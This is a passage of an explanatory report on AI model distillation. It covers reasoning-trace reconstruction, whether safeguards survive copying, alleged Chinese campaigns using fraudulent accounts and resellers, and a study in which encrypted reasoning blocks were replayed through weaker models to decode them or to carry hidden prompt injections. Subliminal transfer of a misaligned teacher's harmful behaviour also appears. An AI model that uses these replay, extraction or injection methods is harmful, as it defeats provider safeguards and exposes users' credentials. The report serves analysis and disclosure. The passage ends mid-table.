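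The runs with R1-Weak are closer to the situation that worries providers, in which the closed model is much stronger than anything the copier has. Training on the reconstructed traces gave scores 10.0 points higher on MATH500 and 11.9 points higher on JEEBench than training on R1-Weak's own traces, so the answers from GPT-5.4 mini must have helped a good deal. But the student gained only 2.0 and 3.3 points over its scores before training, and it got worse at programming. Zhang and colleagues have shown that hiding the trace doesn't prevent the transfer of reasoning ability, but not that a copier can get most of a strong model's ability this way, since GPT-5.4 mini itself scores 91.4% on MATH500 and 85.1% on JEEBench. More queries may help, as the MATH500 score in a separate series of runs rose from 67.0% with 5,000 queries to 80.8% with 15,000.

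Surprisingly, training on a stronger model's correct answers can damage a student model. The LessWrong post *why does off model sft degrade capabilities* considers several explanations, including that the training forces the student out of a reasoning style that suits it. For example, Qwen models normally use particular formatting for maths, but stop doing so after training on Llama-8B's outputs. This explanation would fit the results of Zhang and colleagues, though they didn't test it. Because training on answers can damage the student, a method that outperforms it may still not be very effective.

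Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the reconstructed traces resemble GPT-5.4 mini's real ones. Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison on R1 instead, using training traces from R1-Weak. The reconstructions averaged 4,972 tokens, against 6,131 for the originals. They scored 53 out of 100 for shared tokens, compared with 35 for an ordinary model that was only prompted to write out the reasoning. Two solutions to the same problem will share many numbers and terms anyway, so this overlap is weak evidence of recovery. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), which also reconstructs reasoning from visible responses, warns that a more accurate student doesn't prove that anyone has recovered the original reasoning.

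Reconstructed reasoning traces can train a student model about as well as the real ones. Zhang and colleagues trained their reconstructing model on R1's own traces. Qwen scored 74.4% on MATH500 after training on the reconstructed traces, compared with 72.2% after training on the real ones. They suggest this is because R1's traces contain dead ends, while a model that already knows the answer writes a direct route to it. Copiers have also obtained the real hidden traces through flaws in providers' APIs, which removes the need for reconstruction.

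### How much the exact trace adds

OpenAI ran an internal experiment to test what a copier gains from seeing a model's exact reasoning traces. It trained two copies of the same pretrained student model. One learned from the teacher's final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions, all of which an ordinary user can see, while the other had access to the exact reasoning traces. The tasks were programming and defensive cybersecurity, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). OpenAI wanted to know how much cyber ability would transfer through such harmless tasks.

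After supervised fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests. After OpenAI gave both students reinforcement learning, that student led only when allowed the largest amount of computing tested per answer, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* says the advantage "persisted at higher inference budgets" but leaves out the other student's lead at lower ones.

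OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the spread of offensive cyber skills. The experiment supports this better than a comparison of unrelated models would, because the students began with identical parameters. The results are still mixed. The reversal may have occurred because a student that has learned long reasoning needs a large budget to finish it, but this is a guess. Neither press account gives the size of any difference, so the result shows at most the direction of the effect. The experiment also measures only what the trace adds to the visible material that OpenAI used as its baseline, and a student can learn plenty of cyber skills from that material alone.

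### Whether safeguards get lost

The companies' main safety argument is that a student model can acquire dangerous abilities without the teacher's safeguards. OpenAI gives the example of someone who distils a model's cyber skills into a student and uses the student for attacks that the original model would have refused to help with or that its safeguards would have blocked.

Some safeguards can't transfer because they aren't part of the model. Providers run separate classifiers that check requests and answers, and they close the accounts of people who misuse the service. Someone who runs a copied model on their own machines has none of these safeguards unless they build them. The same is true of any downloadable model, however its developer trained it.

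A student can learn refusals, though, because they are part of the teacher's behaviour. Gudibande and colleagues found that the models they trained to imitate ChatGPT produced less toxic text than the base model, so some of the teacher's restraint carried over. But a student learns to refuse only if its training data contain refusals. Someone collecting maths and programming solutions will collect few refusals, and someone who wants a model without limits will delete any they find.

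Training can also weaken safeguards that the student already had. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, on the Alpaca data, which were meant to be harmless. The share of harmful requests that received a clearly harmful answer rose from 0.3% to about 16%. With Dolly, a set of instructions and answers written by people, the share rose from 0.6% to about 19%. Fine-tuning therefore weakened the refusals whether the answers came from another model or from people.

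Students trained on a reasoning model's answers show a similar pattern. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Zhou and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs was less safe than the original Llama. The comparison is fair because both models are public. But R1 itself had weak safeguards, so the training may have passed on R1's unsafe behavior as well as weakening the student's original safeguards.

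Safety scores for other companies' models can't settle the matter without such a before-and-after comparison. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that, when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals), a version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This shows that R1 lacked effective safeguards, but that could be because DeepSeek had put little work into them, regardless of whether it had copied from OpenAI.

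It is also unclear whether Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was trained on a stronger model's answers. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reported that K3 responds to some prompts with text strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the researchers who found this said it can't establish distillation. Moonshot has denied creating K3 that way, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. A poor result in a safety test therefore wouldn't show that copying had removed K3's safeguards.

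The risk the companies describe is real, but "lost in copying" is a poor description of it. Distillation lets a developer obtain abilities quickly, and the developer must then choose whether to do its own safety work. Anyone who trains a strong model from scratch has the same choice.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In one special case, a student does pick up behaviour that its training data don't visibly contain. Cloud, Le and colleagues called this *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned another copy of the same model on only the numbers. The student then chose the owl more than 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, compared with 12% before training. In another experiment, the teacher had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. Its students gave harmful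 answers about 10% of the time, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The effect depended on a shared starting point. It mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. The mathematics gives a reason. Suppose the student has parameters θ and the teacher θ + δ, where δ is a small change that gave the teacher its new trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each parameter. If training minimises the squared difference between outputs, the student's first small step is proportional to JᵀJδ. The component of that step in the direction of δ is proportional to

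δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|²

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's parameters, or at worst not away from them, even if the input has nothing to do with the trait. With different starting parameters there is no common δ, and the argument fails.

Someone copying a closed model normally starts from a different base model, so training on the teacher's maths solutions is unlikely to pass on its caution or its hidden faults. The finding matters more to a company that distils one version of its own model into another, because filtering the data may not keep out a bad trait.

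### What imitation leaves out

A student model learns best in the fields the copier's questions cover. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on R1's real reasoning traces. Its MATH500 score rose from 42.1% to 59.6%, but its LiveCodeBench score fell from 13.1% to 9.8%. They attributed the drop to a mismatch between the traces' mathematical style and the requirements of the programming tasks. When they gave a Llama student answers without reasoning for programming questions and kept reconstructed reasoning for the others, its score on HumanEval+, a test of short programs, rose from 20.7% to 51.2%, while its MATH500 score fell by about two points. A copier who wants a general substitute for a frontier model therefore has to collect data across many fields and decide what kind of data suits each.

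The student's capacity also limits what it can learn. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9% on AIME, while its 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% with the same teacher and data. A small student may copy the length and style of a reasoning trace without being able to carry out the steps.

Imitation also gives the student no direct way to surpass its teacher, since the loss is lowest when the student writes exactly what the teacher would. Developers can then use reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems and learns from checked results. DeepSeek reported that this improved its distilled models considerably, and omitted it only to measure the effect of distillation alone. It also expected that surpassing the best current models would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A copier who has both can use the teacher's traces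 to skip the early part of the work, so the traces are more useful to a well-equipped rival than to an amateur with a 7-billion-parameter model.

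## The distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT and Gemini

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI and Microsoft soon claimed that DeepSeek had trained the model partly on ChatGPT's output. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that the two companies were also closing accounts they suspected of distillation. In a memo of 12 February 2026 to the House select committee on China, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees got round its access restrictions by using third-party routers and unauthorised resellers, which conceal where a request comes from. Taipei Times (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim to have detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences.

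*OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, calls the memo new evidence. But the brief relays only a description of methods, with no number of accounts or queries and nothing an outsider could check.

Google published its own findings on the same day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. The prompts covered many kinds of tasks, and Google concluded that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

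Google blamed researchers and private companies around the world for the campaign but named none of them. Witnesses before Congress have since cited Google's report as a case of Chinese distillation, which its account of the campaign doesn't support. They include Yusuf Mahmood in the House and Helen Toner (2026), in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*.

### Anthropic's account of three campaigns

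Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, working through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the accounts broke its regional rules as well as its terms on how customers may use Claude's output.

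| Company | Exchanges | What it sought from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, use and coordination of tools |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the traffic and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%, but DeepSeek's requests were well chosen for training. Some had Claude grade answers against a rubric, to produce rewards for reinforcement learning. Others, according to Anthropic, gave Claude a finished answer and asked for the reasoning that might have led to it, a task for which Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model. DeepSeek also asked Claude for harmless versions of questions about dissidents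 and party leaders. Anthropic supposes that DeepSeek was teaching its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. It later focused on extracting and reconstructing Claude's reasoning traces.

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The quick switch shows that someone was watching Anthropic's releases closely, but by itself it is weak evidence of distillation, because ordinary customers also switch quickly when a better model appears.

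### Transfer stations and pools of accounts

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is fewer than 700 per account on average. A programmer could have that many with a coding assistant in a few weeks, so no single account had to look unusual.

Customers in China often reach American models through "transfer stations", businesses that resell access. When a customer sends a request, the station's software picks an account from a pool and forwards the request through a server elsewhere, often in Hong Kong or Singapore. The answer comes back the same way. If the provider bans the account, the software uses another. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

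*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists four kinds of clue that a provider can use to detect distillation: the prompts, the customer's identity, the network address and the pattern of behaviour over time. Bought accounts hide the identity, foreign servers hide the address, and mixing customers' traffic together obscures the pattern of behaviour. A station can't hide the prompts, because the model has to read them to answer, but the provider may not realise that prompts from hundreds of accounts belong together.

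This trade is fairly open, and sellers advertise on Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese shopping sites. CNAS reports that the leading reseller of Claude access has made over 50,000 sales. CloseAI, a large transfer station that claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses. Many people use these services for ordinary coding, translation or drafting, so traffic from a transfer station isn't in itself a sign of distillation. The station's operator may also be able to read all the traffic.

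Legitimate intermediaries make detection harder too. A router such as OpenRouter can send requests under its own credentials and divide a customer's traffic among several hosts. Amazon offers Claude through its cloud service and promises customers that it won't share their prompts or the model's answers with the model's developer. If someone copying a model uses Anthropic's API, a cloud service and a router at the same time, each company sees only part of the campaign.

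### From an account to a company

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence by examining IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in synchronised patterns, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the company. Metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff there. Anthropic also checked the timing of MiniMax's traffic against the company's published product plans.

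If these descriptions are accurate, they are good evidence that people at the three companies used Claude without permission. Outsiders cannot check them and must rely on a competitor's word, because Anthropic published none of the addresses, account records or request data. Withholding such details is a normal precaution, since the copiers could use them to avoid detection.

The evidence about how the answers were used is weaker, because Anthropic sees the requests but not the training. It infers the purpose from a pattern in which hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Collecting training data explains this pattern much better than office work does, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 16 million exchanges fit it. US agencies have since said that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming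 agent, to write and analyse its own software. An agent makes many requests to finish one task, so some of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges may have come from engineers working on that software.

Some Chinese models call themselves Claude, which is another clue. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a model trained to predict Claude's text learns whatever regularly appears in it, including the name. He thinks this behavior points to training on reasoning text in particular. But the models could also have picked up the name from Claude conversations posted online, so the behavior is suggestive at most. The agencies add that MiniMax used prompt injections to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. They don't give a reason, but a company collecting training data would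 want to keep the name "Claude" out of it.

### The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory

The White House took up the companies' complaint in April. Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, wrote to federal agencies about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", run mostly from China, to copy American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

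The most detailed government accusation followed in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and add three more Chinese developers: Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They say the six have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

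Some of the allegations are specific. Alibaba allegedly used Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its models' programming and customer-service dialogue, and StepFun allegedly drew on nine Claude and GPT models for its Step 4. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop reasoning. The companies also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams.

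The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is "the critical core" of these companies' model development rather than a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the scale they give is only "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which is vaguer than Anthropic's figures and no larger. According to Toner's testimony, the text collections behind frontier models contain many trillions of words. Billions of well-chosen tokens can still matter a great deal late in training, but a large number of queries can't establish that distillation was the core of the process. That would require knowing what else went into the models. The agencies may have intelligence about this that they couldn't publish.

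A more basic problem is that two of the models DeepSeek supposedly copied were released too late. The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled the models on its list "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. Both came out after that period, so neither can have contributed to the version of R1 released in January.

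Later versions of V3 explain part of this. DeepSeek kept the V3 name for V3.1 in August 2025 and V3.2 in December, and V3.2 came late enough for DeepSeek to have used both models for it. The dates in the advisory would still be wrong. The agencies most likely put more than a year of activity under one heading and described it carelessly.

This matters most for R1, the model that started the dispute. Apart from small versions that the advisory names imprecisely, the only listed models available before R1's release are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and neither is a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1 would have been the obvious teacher, but it isn't listed. The list therefore gives little support to the claim that the original R1 got its reasoning from American models. The list fits the updated R1 of mid-2025 better, because Gemini 2.5 was available in preview by then, and FDD notes that some developers suspected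 DeepSeek of training the update on Gemini.

Other entries seem to be there to lengthen the list. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download for free, so nobody needs a transfer station or a false account to query it.

The agencies also allege that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They don't say how much data or what evidence they have. Anthropic's February report can't confirm or refute the allegation, because Fable 5 came out months later. Moonshot denies the allegation, and although K3's reasoning resembles Claude's, that doesn't prove Moonshot trained on Claude's data.

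### The Chinese government's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce answered on 9 September that the accusations had no basis in fact or law. It said that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the United States, and that Washington was treating a normal commercial practice as an attack to protect a monopoly on computing power. The state newspaper Global Times reported the statement at length in *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. The ministry also objected to American companies' "overly broad geographic restrictions" and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the accusations smears, Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.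 *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), also in Global Times, reported the objection that the advisory provided no evidence.

That last complaint is fair, judging by the published document. The rest of the reply mostly defends distillation in general, which the accusers also call legitimate. The ministry doesn't discuss the fraudulent accounts or say whether any of the six companies used them. Its complaint about geographic restrictions comes closest to addressing them, since it suggests that China considers the rules the accounts broke unfair.

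The ministry makes a better point when it says that American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Sequoia Capital, an American investment firm, gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American developer that used synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling. Sequoia answers the charge of double standards by saying that Kimi is an open model whose owner allows this, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the equivalent use of GPT and Claude. The two cases differ in permission and in how the companies got access, but the technique is the same, so the ministry is right that distillation alone doesn't prove wrongdoing.

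Permission doesn't explain everything either. Engadget notes that Musk, under cross-examination in his lawsuit against OpenAI, admitted that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. The advisory lists xAI's Grok among the victims, but its case against the Chinese companies doesn't mention xAI's use of OpenAI's output.

Western critics raise an older objection, that American companies built their models from other people's writing, much of it scraped from the internet without asking. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls Google's talk of intellectual property theft "a somewhat loaded position". The objection weakens the companies' moral case, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

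### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

In November 2026, Reuters added evidence from outside the American companies and agencies by reviewing more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its report, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026), concludes that distillation from American models has spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, with companies writing software to automate it and specialist workers preparing the material.

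The earliest paper it describes dates from November 2024, two months before R1. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, researchers at Alibaba described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan, a food-delivery company, described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and training a smaller model to organise such work.

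These documents are valuable because the developers were writing about their own work and had no reason to help an accuser. They show that Chinese groups, including staff of a company named in the advisory, trained models on GPT's output and saw no reason to hide it. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

The review doesn't confirm the campaigns that Anthropic and the agencies describe. Its examples involve thousands of answers, not millions, and the student models are mostly small or specialised. None of the examples shows that DeepSeek trained R1 or Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on stolen output, or that anyone used false accounts. The government documents promote distillation in general as a way to bring cheap AI to factories, but they don't direct companies to copy American models. Reuters also learned that Chinese developers had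 recently asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection, which suggests that they were worried about their own practices.

### How many tokens 13 million exchanges contain

Much of the argument about how important the campaigns were depends on how much data they extracted, and Anthropic counts exchanges without saying how long they were or exactly what counts as one. Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, assumes that each response contained between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens. That is plausible for a long reasoning trace or a complete programming session, but far too high if Anthropic counted every step of an agent separately, since a step may be just a short command to run a test.

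The totals in the table are estimates, calculated by multiplying MiniMax's 13 million exchanges by different assumed lengths. The last column compares each total with the size of R1's entire supervised fine-tuning set, which CNAS reports that the research group Epoch AI estimates at 6.4 billion tokens.

| Assumed useful tokens per exchange | Total for 13 million exchanges | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning set |
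|---|---|---|
| 500 (one short step by an agent) | 6.5 billion | 1 |
| 2,000 (a fairly long answer) | 26 billion | 4 |
| 10,000 (Lambert's low figure) | 130 billion | 20 |
| 25,000 (Lambert's high figure) | 325 billion | 51 |

Even the lowest total would be a substantial fine-tuning set. OpenThoughts 3, a public collection of reasoning data, has about 10 billion tokens, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* puts Tülu 3, a general-purpose collection from 2024, at about 500 million. The copier would discard some of the material, because some answers are wrong and many are near-duplicates. Claude's output could still have made up a large part of the data MiniMax used for post-training, the stage that follows pretraining on general text.

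On Lambert's assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to only 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set. CNAS writes that the extracted volume would exceed that set "by orders of magnitude" even if divided among the three companies. Dividing the 150 to 400 billion tokens that CNAS cites equally would give each company 8 to 21 times the set, or roughly one order of magnitude, and the actual division was far from equal.

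Token counts are also a poor measure of the value of the grades DeepSeek wanted, because a grade can be useful even if it is only a few words long.

### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic says that the Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on extracted capabilities. It has a stake in the answer, because it has long supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and uses this claim to defend them.

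Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a security research centre at Georgetown University, finds strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. But she thinks it unlikely that this is the only or even the primary reason they keep up. Part of her argument is that distillation mostly supplies data for certain stages of training, so a company still needs computing power, a model design and people who know how to train the model.

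Lambert's view is similar, but he puts more weight on the fine-tuning that first gives a model its reasoning habits. He calls distillation a key step in that stage, for which developers have used about a million prompts. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax and Moonshot both exceeded that number, but DeepSeek didn't. Lambert describes some of the samples in the dispute as very small, probably enough to start off an internal model or run a minor experiment.

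A small volume of data can still have a large effect. Muennighoff and colleagues showed this with 1,000 traces, though they taught one narrow skill to a base model that was already strong.

CNAS takes the agencies' side, with better arguments than the advisory offers. It argues that capable companies in a competitive market would not put this much effort into distillation unless it helped them. It adds that China has few firms that sell expert-written training data, so developers may be getting from Claude what American companies buy from contractors. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* disputes the second point, predicting that Chinese suppliers will appear if there is demand. CNAS's first argument shows that distillation is worthwhile, which almost nobody disputes, but not that it is the main source of a model's ability.

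Comparing finished models is unlikely to show how much distillation helped. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming tests than on abstract puzzles. This could be because their makers copied the skills that are easiest to copy or, as CNAS points out, because they spent more effort on commercially useful skills. A proper test would train one model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. It would need the developer's base model and private data, and CNAS estimates that it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

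An easier test may come if American providers manage to close off access. Interconnected predicts a temporary setback for companies that rely on distillation, with independent developers suffering most because large technology groups such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data.

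## How encrypted reasoning was read back through the API

Anthropic says Moonshot tried to extract Claude's hidden reasoning traces. In the summer of 2026 there was a fairly direct way to get them, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all sending customers the hidden reasoning in encrypted form. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) showed that a customer could get a provider's own models to read it out. This worked because the providers had put too few limits on where a customer could use an encrypted block, and it didn't require breaking the encryption.

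### Why customers hold the encrypted reasoning

Providers hide reasoning traces mainly to stop competitors training on them, but also because a trace can contain harmful information that the answer leaves out. Developers train models to keep such information out of their answers. They are reluctant to train the reasoning in the same way, because the model may then learn to write innocent-looking traces that are useless for monitoring it.

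The model still needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues. Otherwise, a programming agent that has worked out why a test fails would have to start again after each tool call. The provider could store the reasoning, but these APIs are often stateless, meaning the server keeps nothing between requests and the customer's program sends the whole conversation each time. This saves storage, suits customers who want the provider to retain no data, and makes it easy to move a conversation to another model. The provider therefore sends the reasoning to the customer's program as an encrypted block, which the program returns with the next request.

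No provider had published its scheme by July 2026, but the blocks appear to use authenticated encryption with associated data. The provider holds a secret key K and picks a fresh number N for each block. It then computes:

(C, T) = Encrypt(K, N, A, R)

R is the reasoning and C is its encrypted form. A is the associated data, such as a key's identification number, which travels unencrypted. T is a short tag that depends on all the other values. When the block comes back, the provider checks the tag and rejects the block if anyone has altered N, A or C. Without K, nobody can read the reasoning or forge a block, although the length of C shows roughly how long the reasoning is.

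The check covers who is sending the block, and in which conversation, only if the provider has put that information into A. Otherwise a genuine block passes no matter who sends it or in which conversation. Cryptographers call this reuse a replay attack.

### A genuine block in the wrong conversation

Panfilov and colleagues found that the providers accepted encrypted reasoning blocks in other conversations, so customers could place a piece of reasoning next to any request. The providers also accepted blocks sent from other users' accounts, which let strangers use blocks they had found online. Many combinations of models from the same provider accepted each other's blocks, so an attacker could pick the model with the weakest safeguards.

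That choice mattered because a model can only use earlier reasoning if it receives it as plain text. Providers had trained their strongest models to refuse to disclose their reasoning, but had given their cheaper models less of this training. An attacker could therefore use a weaker model as a confused deputy, prompting it to write out a stronger model's reasoning. Monitoring of the stronger model would show only an ordinary request, or no request if the attacker had taken the encrypted reasoning from someone else's published session.

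No other Claude model the team tested could use blocks from Claude Fable 5, which suggests that Anthropic could already have restricted other blocks to one model.

### How closely the decoded text matched

The researchers had no original traces to compare with the decoded text, so they compared lengths. Providers bill for reasoning tokens and report how many a model used. For each model, the team compared the reported token count with the length of the decoded trace on 120 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. In a summary for the security company Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues give a median ratio of 1.00 between the two lengths for all three providers, with 82% to 89% of traces within 5% of the original length.

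Two texts of the same length can still contain different words. For OpenAI and Google, the lengths also match partly because the team decoded each block repeatedly, up to 50 times for OpenAI, and kept the versions closest to the reported length. The team didn't select Claude's traces by length, so the Claude result is better evidence.

The privacy study described below offers a stronger check. The team recovered 704 sensitive items from the hidden reasoning in real users' sessions, and all but 64 also appeared elsewhere in the same session. The decoding model received the block without the surrounding conversation and couldn't have guessed a long random key. The decoded text must therefore contain a good deal of the real reasoning, though nobody outside the companies can check every word.

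The researchers estimated that decoding 10,000 traces would cost about $720, assuming that the decoding model reads and writes 12,000 tokens for each trace and succeeds the first time. At that rate, the 1,000 traces that Muennighoff and colleagues needed for their student model would have cost $72. The estimate excludes the cost of generating the reasoning, which an attacker could avoid by using published sessions, and the cost of the repeated attempts that OpenAI's models required. The whole study used about $30,000 of API credits.

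It is less clear how much a copier would have gained. Panfilov and colleagues didn't train a student on the decoded traces. They cite the improvement Zhang and colleagues got from reconstructed traces, but reconstructed traces trained a student about as well as real ones there. The flaw therefore saved a copier the work of reconstructing traces, but training on the decoded ones may not have produced a much better student.

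The decoded reasoning could also contain harmful details missing from the answer. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave carmakers sensible advice on preventing theft, while its hidden reasoning discussed known weaknesses of particular cars. A filter that checks only answers can therefore miss harmful details in the reasoning. But the information was already widely reported, so this single example doesn't show that the flaw gave anyone a dangerous new ability.

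### Passwords in published sessions

Researchers and programmers sometimes publish complete records of an agent's sessions so that others can reproduce its work. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 of these sessions from the code-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks of reasoning. They found 182 credentials and 367 items of personal data. These totals include benchmark sessions, in which agents often work with the details of invented people.

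| | All sessions | Real users' sessions | Of these, found only in hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Personal data | 367 | 204 | 13 |

The 126 credentials from real users included 62 API keys and 33 passwords. All the counts are approximate because an LLM sorted the findings. It was told to count a well-formed key even if the text described it as revoked, and to count doubtful cases as real, so the totals could be too high. But they could also be too low, because the second round of sorting covered only 6,950 of the 27,165 blocks flagged in the first.

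Most of these secrets were already visible to anyone who read the sessions, so the last column better measures what the hidden reasoning added. Its figures are much smaller than the headline ones. Even so, the flaw meant that removing a password from the visible text wasn't a reliable precaution. The person removing it couldn't see whether a block also contained it, and couldn't cut it out of a block without making the block invalid.

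Asking the agent to clean up the session could make matters worse, because the model would reread the conversation and, in its hidden reasoning, list the secrets it had to remove. In one published session, GPT-5.2 Codex did this with API keys while preparing a repository for release. A user's only reliable option before publishing was to delete every encrypted reasoning block, but this also removed the saved reasoning that someone would need to continue the work.

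The researchers expect private session records to contain more secrets than public ones. This is plausible because people are usually more careful with what they publish. An attacker would first have to obtain the private records.

### Instructions inside a hidden block

The flaw also let an attacker insert a malicious instruction into another person's session. The attacker couldn't forge an encrypted block, but could get a model to reason about the instruction and keep the genuine block that resulted. If the attacker hid this block in a shared session and someone resumed the session, the model treated the instruction as its own earlier reasoning. Neither the user nor a filter on the visible conversation could read this prompt injection.

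Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated the attack twice. In one case, a user asked for a script to add a slide to a presentation, and the model wrote one that also uploaded the presentation to another server. A careful user could have noticed the upload command in the script. In the other case, an agent resumed a long research task and uploaded its notes after every change, so the user had no script to inspect beforehand. The researchers don't report how often such attacks succeed. The victim also has to load a session from someone else, which most users have little reason to do.

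### Comparing Claude's reasoning with that of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

The team used Claude's decoded reasoning to look for signs that recent open models had been trained on it. They gave an open model the first few words of a Claude Opus 4.8 trace, let it continue, and measured whether its writing became more like Claude's.

The first test used 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. The opening was the first 1% of Claude's trace, sometimes only five tokens. The scores below measure how many words and short phrases the model's visible answer shared with the beginning of Claude's answer. The team drew batches of up to 100 answers and scored the closest match in each. Inkling, the model from Thinking Machines, was the comparison.

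| | Without Claude's opening | With Claude's opening |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, science and maths | 0.160 | 0.305 |
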